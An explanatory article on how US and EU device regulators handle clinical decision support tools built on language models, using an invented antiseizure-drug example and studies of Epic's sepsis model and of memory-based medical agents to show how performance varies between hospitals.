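# How Medical Device Regulators Treat Clinical AI Tools That Learn or Move Between Hospitals Without Retraining

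## What are these tools, and what does a device regulator look at?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. Older systems mostly follow fixed rules, such as alerting a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact, or compute a risk score from a handful of measurements. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible replies to the text it is given. Such a tool can read a clinic letter, pick out the relevant history and suggest a treatment in ordinary prose.

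Medical device regulators often decide whether a company may sell a tool of this kind for use on patients. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union, national authorities and private assessment bodies share the work. Device law developed around products that are finished when they leave the factory, such as pacemakers and infusion pumps. By contrast, a language model tool may give different advice in two hospitals, or in the same hospital at different times, even though nobody there has retrained its model.

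### The tool and its four sources of variation

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. A frozen model keeps the same weights after release. Companies that sell clinical tools usually start from a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company has trained. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers on digital health, gives the example of two products built on the same foundation model. One finds tumour tissue in biopsy images, and the other is a chatbot for discussing the image and the pathology report.

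The company builds the rest of the product around the model. A prompt gives the model standing instructions in plain text. A retrieval system searches a store of documents, such as treatment guidelines, and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input. Connections to the electronic patient record fetch notes, test results and prescriptions. *AGENTEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that work through raw hospital records, gave the model more than 19 software tools for this purpose, including keyword search, filtering by date and direct database queries. Safeguards then check the draft answer and may block or alter it, for instance when a dose exceeds a set maximum. The deployed configuration is the model and all these other parts as a hospital runs them.

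A product can change even when its model is frozen. The model's answer is *y* = *f*<sub>w</sub>(*p*, *d*, *r*, *m*), where *w* stands for the weights, *p* the prompt, *d* the retrieved documents, *r* the patient's record and *m* any stored memory of earlier cases. Freezing the model fixes only *w*. The other four terms can differ between hospitals, and any of them can change *y*.

In an invented example, a company sells a tool that reads the clinic notes of people with epilepsy and recommends antiseizure drugs, with a dose and a short reason. Three hospitals run the same frozen model. Hospital A is a university hospital with its own epilepsy specialists, Hospital B treats only children, and Hospital C is a rural general hospital with no neurologist. Research systems already come close to this. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues,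 2026) describes one that reads notes from children's epilepsy clinics in Uganda and proposes drug regimens.

*Local configuration.* Each hospital chooses some settings when it installs the tool. Hospital C's pharmacy stocks only a few antiseizure drugs, so its staff add a line to the prompt that restricts recommendations to those drugs. Hospital A adds a line telling the tool to refer anyone for whom two drugs have already failed to the epilepsy clinic. Because of one line in the prompt, a man with newly diagnosed focal seizures, which begin in one part of the brain, might get a recommendation for lamotrigine at A and for carbamazepine at C. Both drugs are ordinary first choices.

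*Local documents and data.* If hospital B has left a superseded guideline in its document store, the model will receive it and may well follow it. Gaps in the record can do more harm because nothing on the screen reveals them. The kidneys clear levetiracetam, a common antiseizure drug, so patients with poor kidney function need a lower dose. Hospital A's record passes kidney results to the tool as numbers, but hospital C keeps results from an outside laboratory as scanned images that the tool cannot read. The tool at hospital C therefore recommends a full dose for a patient who needs a reduced one. Record systems can differ substantially even within one institution. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, the two research databases that Liao and colleagues use, come from the same Boston hospital but differ in table layout and in how much information they hold.

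*Learned memory.* Some tools store text or cases as they work and consult them later. In Rajesh and colleagues' system, one call to the model proposes three regimens, a second compares them with what the doctor prescribed and writes down a possible lesson, and a third selects what enters the memory. In the simpler of their two versions, a new rule needs support from at least two separate clinic visits. Liao and colleagues store lessons with a numerical summary of the patient's record, so that the model later receives lessons from patients similar to the current one. The model's weights don't change in either system.

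Suppose the antiseizure tool does the same at hospital A. After six months, its memory holds the useful lesson that doctors there avoid levetiracetam in patients with a history of depression. But lamotrigine also ran short for two months, so the doctors prescribed other drugs, and the tool mistakenly stored the substitution as a preference that remains after the shortage ends. Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge that a model matching local practice may also learn local resource constraints. Their own system learned from 50 patients before the test began. A company could likewise build a memory once and close it, making it one more fixed component. If the company leaves the memory open, the product at hospital A changes slightly every week.

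*An update by the supplier.* The foundation model's developer may replace the model with a new version, which changes *w* itself. The supplier has then retrained the model, though neither the tool's maker nor the hospital has retrained anything. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of recent FDA thinking, lists what a supplier's model can influence, including when the tool refuses to answer, how it formats its output, and which content policies apply. If the format changes from "1,000 mg per day" to "500 mg twice daily", a safeguard that looks for the daily total may read 500 and let an excessive dose through. The update reaches hospitals A, B and C on the same night, whereas the other three sources of variation tend to change the tool at one hospital at a time, so that it behaves differently from one hospital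 to another.

According to the FDA briefing paper, generative products can also give different outputs for identical inputs, so a single discrepancy between two hospitals may be due to chance. A tester has to run the same case several times at each hospital before attributing the difference to the configuration.

### What the regulator authorises

A device regulator authorises a product for an intended use. Its decision does not certify the foundation model for medicine in general or license a hospital to run AI.

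In US law a device is, among other things, an article intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Whether a product qualifies therefore depends on its intended use, meaning what the manufacturer says it is for, on which patients and by whom. The FDA can also infer intended use from the product's design and how the company distributes it, so a disclaimer alone does not decide the question. The agency's briefing paper treats foundation models as generally outside the definition because their developers generally offer them for no particular medical purpose. A product that uses one to recommend epilepsy treatment may still be a device. Congress has excluded some decision support for clinicians, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that one of the tests is whether the clinician can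 independently review the basis for a recommendation.

Suppose the antiseizure tool is a device, and its maker describes it as software that recommends drugs to neurologists treating adults with epilepsy. The description names no hospital, but only hospital A fits it, because hospital B's patients are children and hospital C's users are general physicians. To sell the tool to B and C for those uses, the company would have to widen the intended use and support the wider version with evidence.

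Language models make such boundaries harder to maintain. The FDA's briefing paper describes a product for summarising a conversation between a patient and a clinician. If the model adds a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned, the product has in effect moved from note-taking to diagnosis without the company intending it.

The manufacturer is legally responsible for the device's safety, performance and monitoring, even when it buys components from a supplier. The FDA's long-standing guidance on off-the-shelf software, which the briefing paper repeats, states that a manufacturer using such software gives up control over the software's life cycle but "still bears the responsibility for the continued safe and effective performance" of the device. For the antiseizure tool, this means the company is responsible for any effect the supplier's update has on doses at hospital C, even though it may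 know little about how the supplier trained the model.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA returned to the subject in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with questions for the public. Its central idea, quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, is that the FDA would evaluate the final product "as configured" for actual use instead of testing the foundation model by itself. The configured product is the right thing to test, since all the variation described above belongs to it. However, the antiseizure tool has three configurations, and the phrase does not settle which one the manufacturer should submit.

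The discussion paper is not binding. The FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it has received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance documents followed years later. As of December 2026, the ordinary device rules therefore still govern these tools.

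Those rules sort devices by risk. The FDA places each device in Class I, II or III, with stricter controls at each step, and exempts most of the lowest-risk devices from review before sale. For the rest there are three main routes to market:

- A 510(k) notification suits a device of low or moderate risk that resembles one already lawfully on sale. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to the older one, its "predicate".
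- A De Novo request suits a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. If the FDA grants it, later products can use that device as theirs.
- Premarket approval is the full review for high-risk devices, and it demands the most evidence.

The European Union has no central agency that authorises devices in this way. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the manufacturer assigns the product to Class I, IIa, IIb or III and compiles the technical and clinical evidence. For anything above Class I, the manufacturer then takes that evidence to a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. If the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the Union. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and the market.

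### How people describe performance

"Validation" has several meanings in this field, and people often confuse them. Internal validation tests a tool on patients from the same places that supplied its development data, ideally patients the developers set aside beforehand. External validation uses patients from other places. Local validation uses the patients and systems of the hospital that will run the tool. If the company developed the antiseizure tool on records from hospital A, a test at hospital B is external, but it gives little evidence of how the tool will handle the scanned laboratory results at hospital C.

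In machine learning, a validation set is a small batch of cases used to choose between versions of a model. Rajesh and colleagues used 20 patients for this, separate from the 50 who supplied the lessons. Device engineers use "validation" more broadly, to mean evidence that the finished product meets its users' needs and its intended use. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the FDA's new terms "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" essentially describe verification and validation in the engineering sense, and doubts that the new names add clarity.

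Two properties matter most when a tool predicts a risk. The first is discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. Suppose the antiseizure tool also estimates each patient's chance of another seizure within a year. It discriminates well if it gives higher estimates to patients who go on to have a seizure than to those who don't. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each patient who had a seizure is paired with each patient who did not, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who had a seizure received the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

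Calibration is agreement between the predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. Of 100 patients with an estimate of 30%, about 30 should have a seizure. A tool can keep its discrimination but lose its calibration when it moves to a new hospital. Suppose that patients at hospital C often miss doses because the nearest pharmacy is far away, which makes everyone's risk higher than at hospital A but leaves their ranking by risk unchanged. The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the ranking, but among 100 patients with an estimate of 30%, perhaps 50 now have a seizure. If the hospital refers patients to a specialist only when their estimate is above 40%, it will refer none of these 100, although their true risk as a group is about 50%. A company that reports only an AUROC from hospital C would miss this problem.

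Drug recommendations need a different measure because there is no single event to predict. Rajesh and colleagues counted a visit as correct when one of the system's three proposals exactly matched the drugs the treating doctor prescribed. They note that a match does not prove that the regimen was best for the patient. At hospital C, where general physicians prescribe from a short list, a tool could match their prescriptions nearly every time and still do patients little good.

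Drift is a change in performance over time from any cause, such as new kinds of patients, a new drug, a redesigned form in the record system, or a supplier's update. Lenz points out that performance may drift even when the manufacturer has made no discrete change. This is a problem for device law because the usual trigger for new testing is a design change.

A silent trial, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, is one way to learn how a tool behaves in a hospital before it can hurt anyone. The tool runs on live cases in the real workflow, but the people giving care do not see its output. At hospital C, a silent trial of a few weeks would probably expose the missing kidney results, because a reviewer could compare the tool's doses with the laboratory reports. The trial could not show how physicians respond to the advice, because they never see it. It also could not show whether patients would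 have done better on the tool's drugs, because they took the ones their doctors chose.

### Three questions that people confuse

Now suppose the company has widened the tool's intended use to include general physicians, the regulator has authorised it on that basis, and hospital C is about to switch it on. Someone at the hospital asks whether the tool "needs validating" there. That question combines three separate issues.

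One is the factual question of whether the tool works at hospital C. A regulator's certificate cannot establish this, because the evidence behind it came from other patients and perhaps from a record system that delivered kidney results as numbers. Researchers tend to call for local testing. Rajesh and colleagues write that any use of their system in care would need prospective validation at the site and monitoring of calibration and drift. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care (2025)*, an article in the medical journal JAMA, similarly puts recurrent local monitoring after sale at the centre of how health AI should develop. These are statements about good practice and do not create a legal duty.

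Another question is whether the law requires proof that the tool works at this hospital before anyone uses it there. The answer depends on the intended use, any conditions the regulator attached and whether the installation alters the device. Installing the same tool at a new hospital is different from using it on a new patient group or rewriting its prompt. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that an authorised change plan can cover local adaptations, so some site-specific changes may already have permission. A tool may be lawful to use at a hospital where it performs badly, or may perform well there in a use that the regulator hasn't authorised.

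Interests clash openly over who must supply the proof. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is strong for anything that originates in the model or the supplier's updates, which a rural hospital has no means of inspecting. It is weaker for the scanned laboratory results, which the hospital's staff can see but the company cannot unless the hospital gives it access. Hall Render advises organisations that use these tools to plan for their own local validation and performance review. The FDA has left the division of responsibility open and, according to Arnold & Porter, asks in its discussion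 paper how manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions and professional societies should share the work of monitoring after sale.

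## How well does performance carry over from one hospital to another?

Much of the evidence on whether a tool will work at a new hospital comes from software of an older kind than language models. Many American hospitals run a program that scans every inpatient's record and alerts staff when the risk of sepsis looks high. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and prompt treatment saves lives. One of the most widely used of these programs is a statistical predictor from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic record systems. Hundreds of hospitals have installed it, and several research groups have independently measured its performance, so it shows how one product can perform at many hospitals.

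### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version in 2018. Every 15 minutes, it combined measurements from the record into a score between 0 and 100, using weights the company had fixed in advance.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the alarms were right, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added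 little to what clinicians were already doing, because it picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics on time.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to the way Epic built the model. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores that arrived after a clinician had intervened.

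Singh added that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, because the two groups had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore has at least three possible causes: a new hospital, a new definition and stricter timing. The study doesn't separate them, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of moving a tool between hospitals than people often assume. It still strongly supports the view that a buyer may not get the performance a vendor reports.

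*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model depends on when it makes its prediction. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the model's accuracy was 62% on data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence of benefit to patients. Both findings could be true, because an alarm that only confirms what a doctor already suspects may still prompt the doctor to act sooner.

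In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. Hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients, which changes its weights. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. At each one, the new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version did better at all four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

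| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

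The column of scores has the most direct practical consequence. Michigan needed a setting of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's setting of 37. All four health systems had already fine-tuned the model on their own patients, so the differences in the table remained even after local training. The study can't show how the model would have performed without that training.

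Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, came closer to testing a pure transfer. They ran the second version as Epic ships it, with no local training, in a silent trial at three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. Over 31,951 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the four systems that had fine-tuned the model. At a threshold of 25, Epic's recommended starting point, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. The trial used the developers' definition of sepsis, which removes one of the problems in the 2021 study.

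When Tuttle and colleagues judged the same trial's predictions hour by hour, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62 and staff would have seen 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual method reduces each stay to one score, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who develop sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore doesn't count earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave within hours, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm about them. The hourly figures are closer to daily work because nurses experience the model as a series of alerts.

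In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, another Boston system, then ran it silently on 198,494 new ones. Its AUROC was 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the two small critical access hospitals. The ranking of patients carried over well among these hospitals, which belong to one organisation, share a record system and all contributed training data. The AUROC for individual predictions looking eight hours ahead was 0.84, compared with 0.62 at Tufts. Local training may explain some of that gap, but the Tufts method compares patients at the same hour of their stay, which is harder than comparing all predictions at once.

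Many hospitals have not moved to the better version. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Why one tool gives different results

The first version had the same weights at every hospital, but its published AUROCs range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as Tuttle and colleagues note. Several mechanisms can produce such differences, and most would also affect a language model.

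The simplest is prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. Take a tool with a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90 of every 100 who don't. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 patients and 10% of them have the condition. The tool flags 80 of the 100 who have it and 90 of the 900 who don't. Of its 170 alerts, 80 are right, or 47%. At a second hospital, where the prevalence is 2%, the tool flags 16 of the 20 patients with the condition and 98 of the 980 without it. Now 16 of 114 alerts are right, or 14%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*, the share of alerts that are right, known as the positive predictive value, is

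*PPV* = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

The tool is unchanged, but staff at the second hospital see about six false alerts for every true one, compared with roughly one at the first, and may reasonably start to ignore the alerts. The table above shows the same effect. MetroHealth had higher AUROC and specificity than Oregon, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

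The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but they often change between hospitals because case mix, the range of conditions and degrees of illness among patients, also differs. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68% of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Such patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital whose emergency department treats many patients with minor conditions will therefore report a higher AUROC than a referral centre, even if the tool is no better at the difficult distinctions. Consistent with this, the four-system study by Wong and colleagues found the weakest performance at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large referral centres with sicker patients and longer stays.

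Predictors can also be less informative for one group of patients than for another. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, an analysis of a single hospital, reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Significance depends partly on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference. Still, lactate, a blood test that rises when tissues lack oxygen, was the only variable consistently associated with sepsis in all nine services.

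Coding and definitions affect a tool's measured performance about as much as the patients do. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis, one each for research, hospital quality reporting and public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. That spread of 0.09, from the same tool and patients, is nearly as large as the spread among the four health systems. If two hospitals compare results without agreeing on a definition, any difference may come from the definitions they used.

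Documentation varies too. Rajesh and colleagues studied two groups of Ugandan children with epilepsy, one with notes in a spreadsheet and the other with notes in PDF files. Seizure frequency was missing from 47% of visits in the first group and 81% in the second, and age at first seizure was missing from 14% and 84%. A predictor that relies on those two facts would lack them far more often in the second group, however well its developers had built it.

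A model's performance depends partly on how quickly a hospital produces the data it needs. Epic advises against relying on the second version of its sepsis model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The model could not give reliable warning of these cases because the blood test results weren't ready in time. Alert settings also affect performance. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

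The last mechanism, which is harder to see from outside, is that some predictors reflect what clinicians already suspect. Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher on Kamran and colleagues' study, suspected that some of the data behind Epic's first version "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". Dutta and colleagues looked for this in the second version by discarding predictions made after particular orders. Discarding those made after the first order for a blood culture or an intravenous antibiotic made no difference under the research definition, but discarding those made after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

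Predictors based on which tests clinicians order carry over poorly because ordering habits differ between hospitals. Suppose that doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when a patient worries them, while nurses at another order one for everybody with a fever. The order is then a strong sign of sepsis at the first hospital but a weak one at the second. The same problem may affect a language model that reads clinic notes, though less obviously, because a phrase like "will keep a close eye on her" also reflects a clinician's suspicion.

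### Whether language models transfer better

There is some reason to expect language models to carry over between hospitals better than conventional predictors. A conventional predictor needs its inputs in fixed fields, and someone has to map each field to the local record system. A language model can read a note in whatever form the clinic wrote it. It has also been trained on text about a vast range of patients, so a new hospital may differ less from its training data. But prevalence affects any model's alerts in the same way, and no model can use a test result it doesn't receive.

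Few studies have run one frozen language model at several hospitals and reported the results for each. Rajesh and colleagues come close, with the two groups of children just mentioned, cohort A (332 patients) and cohort B (367 patients). Every method that learned from patients learned only from cohort A, and the researchers then tested it on other cohort A patients and on cohort B. The language model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The table gives the share of first visits at which one of a method's three proposals exactly matched the doctor's prescription.

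| Method | One drug, cohort A | One drug, cohort B | Two or more drugs, cohort A | Two or more drugs, cohort B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical model) | 71.3% | 37.7% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 70.2% | 41.5% | 33.6% | 10.4% |
| Language model, basic prompt | 44.4% | 53.1% | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| Language model, prompt refined with clinicians | 78.4% | 76.7% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
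| Language model with learned memory | 89.7% | 87.3% | 30.8% | 40.2% |

When doctors prescribed a single drug, the two statistical models' performance fell by around 30 percentage points between cohorts, while that of the language model with the refined prompt fell by less than two. That prompt had not been fitted to either cohort by a training procedure, so it had less of an advantage on cohort A to lose. The version with learned memory, which lost 2.4 points, is a fairer comparison because it learned from cohort A, as the statistical models did.

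For combinations of drugs, however, both statistical models did more than twice as well on cohort A as the language model with the refined prompt. A hospital that tested the tools only on its own patients could reasonably have preferred the statistical models for these cases, but that would have been the wrong choice for cohort B.

The experiment is limited evidence about language models in general, because the statistical models learned from only 50 patients and saw only a few facts extracted from each note, including the two that are often missing in cohort B. A predictor trained on many thousands of patients may carry over better. Epic's second version, which also uses decision trees, kept an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts without local training.

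The two cohorts are also fairly similar. Rajesh and colleagues describe them as independently collected at Ugandan "referral centers", with different clinicians, patients and prescribing patterns. They do not say which centre supplied which cohort, but the cohorts probably came from separate hospitals. Both had specialist child neurologists and relied on the same country's drug supply, so the experiment does not show how well performance would carry over between Kampala and a rural hospital in Ohio.

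Matching a doctor's prescription can also be easy. At the second and third visits in cohort B, doctors left the drugs unchanged 77% of the time. The version with learned memory matched the doctors in 84% of cases across all of these visits, but in 56% of cases where they changed something.

A language model can also transfer poorly because of patterns learned from its training text. Two neurologists who reviewed the model's reasoning found that it leaned towards Western prescribing, recommending drugs that were hard to obtain locally and making too little use of those on the national list. It also tended to treat every new seizure as a failure of the drug, when an infection may have been the trigger. These errors would probably recur at every hospital in the country, so performance could look stable across two Ugandan cohorts even if the model made the same errors in both. The neurologists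 nonetheless found the model's output acceptable in 104 of 120 judgements, in a sample that deliberately over-represented its mistakes, which suggests that the model is not always wrong when it disagrees with the local doctor.

This evidence suggests that a language model can transfer better than a small statistical model when the task is to choose drugs from narrative notes and the hospitals are similar. The experiment does not support the same conclusion for risk estimates, where calibration matters, or for diagnosis.

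### Memory that grows while the weights stay fixed

Tools that store lessons may also learn things in one hospital that are wrong in the next. The first question is whether such learning works at all.

Li, Du and Guo (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent*, built a diagnostic system with one store for a limited number of recent cases and their outcomes, and another for general rules. When the case store fills up, the model removes some cases and condenses them into rules. The researchers gave the system a stream of emergency cases, each with 200 possible diagnoses, and revealed the correct one after every answer. Their best version averaged 72% accuracy over the whole stream. Its accuracy over the first 100 cases was 35 points higher than over the first ten.

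That version learned partly through changes to its weights. Before the test, the researchers had used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs, to teach it both to diagnose and to manage its memory stores. They froze the weights only for the stream of emergency cases. A test with GPT-5.2, a general model from OpenAI that received no extra training, better isolates the effect of the memory. Its accuracy was 53% without the memory and 69% with it.

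The 16-point gain is substantial, but the measure of improvement over time is less convincing. Between the first ten cases and the first 100, GPT-5.2 improved by 17 points with memory and 13 points without it. Ten cases are too few for a reliable starting point, since a single answer changes the score by ten points. The test also supplied the right diagnosis immediately, whereas a hospital may learn it weeks later or never. The test followed only one stream of cases and did not move a filled memory to a second hospital.

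Memory can also lower scores. In the same experiments, a smaller model that had learned from worked examples scored 57% without the memory and 54% with it. *GSEM* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared several memory methods on sets of medical test questions and cases. One model averaged 66.7% with no memory and 59.9% with a general-purpose method called Mem0. The paper's own method, which records the conditions under which each lesson applies, raised the average to 69.2%.

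Stored lessons can mislead a system in at least two ways. It may retrieve a lesson because most of the conditions match the patient, even though the one that matters does not, or it may retrieve two lessons that contradict each other. Both failures seem more likely after a move. If the lesson that hospital A's antiseizure tool drew from the lamotrigine shortage were transferred to hospital B, the stored text would not indicate that the lesson doesn't apply there.

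One response is to strip lessons of local detail before storing them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, did this for a model that carries out tasks such as finding results and placing orders in a simulated record system. The stored skills leave out patient identifiers, system addresses and specific values. Using these skills raised one frozen model's success rate by almost 23 percentage points. Yang and colleagues leave testing at several sites for future work. They suggest that each hospital could generate its own skills in a local simulator, which would repeat the method at each site rather than transfer skills between hospitals.

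The Ugandan study still comes closest to testing whether a system's memory works at another hospital. Lessons from cohort A raised the match rate on cohort B by 34 points over the basic prompt, averaged across visits, compared with 39 points on cohort A, so most of the benefit carried over. How much carried over depended on how the system wrote its lessons. TextGrad, a rival method that repeatedly rewrites one general instruction, fell from 87% on cohort A to 74% on cohort B for first visits with a single drug. Rajesh and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that a lesson recur across cases before it enters the memory. Removing that requirement from the simpler version of their system lowered its first-visit score by two points on cohort A and 11 on cohort B, which supports their explanation.

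The system's confidence scores also carried over, though not exactly. The system keeps several successive versions of its memory, runs the model with each one to get a prescription, and uses the weighted agreement among the prescriptions as its confidence score. In the half of cases with the highest confidence, its first choice matched the doctor's 90% of the time on cohort A and 95% on cohort B. With a fixed cut-off of 0.85 instead, the match rate was 86% on one cohort and 92% on the other. A hospital that used such a cut-off to decide which patients need a specialist would have to check it against its own cases.

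Rajesh and colleagues also tested transfer between models rather than between hospitals. They took the memory that the 120-billion-parameter model had learned and gave it, unchanged, to a related model with 20 billion parameters. In five of six comparisons, the smaller model did 2 to 6 points better with this memory than with one it had learned itself. The experiment provides little evidence about new patients, but it is relevant to what happens when a supplier replaces the model and keeps the stored memory. At second visits in cohort A, the larger model had a match rate of 84% with this memory, and the smaller model had 72%.

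## When is language model decision support a medical device in the United States?

How much evidence a company must gather before it sells a tool to hospitals A, B and C depends first on whether the tool is a device. A language model product can fall outside US device regulation if its maker doesn't offer it for a medical purpose, as is usually the case with general chatbots. It can also fall outside if it has a medical purpose but fits an exclusion that Congress wrote for some clinical decision support.

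The exclusion dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main US statute on drugs and devices. A software function is not a device if, in its intended use, it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from sensor equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
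3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The test applies to each function separately. If the antiseizure tool gave neurologists a list of drugs and also sounded an alarm during a seizure, the list could fall outside the definition of a device while the alarm stayed within it. The health secretary can also bring an excluded function back under regulation by finding, in a formal order, that it is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

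The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance on how the agency interprets the criteria. It replaced the 2022 version on January 6, 2026, and the FDA made a small correction on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the revision as promoting AI innovation. But the guidance has no policy specific to AI, and mentions it only in the phrase "AI/ML techniques", in a list of methods that a company might describe to users. Applying the criteria to a language model therefore means reasoning from examples about other software.

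### Inputs and recommendations

The antiseizure tool meets Criterion 1 because it reads clinic notes. It would fail if it analysed an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, because an EEG is a signal. A neurologist's written report of the EEG would probably be acceptable, since the FDA treats a clinician's annotated report of a heart tracing as medical information.

Repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA does not count software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry as a device, but it treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, so software that interprets them is a device. The 2026 version adds that routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern. A language model that can query the whole patient record might retrieve hourly readings as well as letters, so its maker would have to control what it can retrieve.

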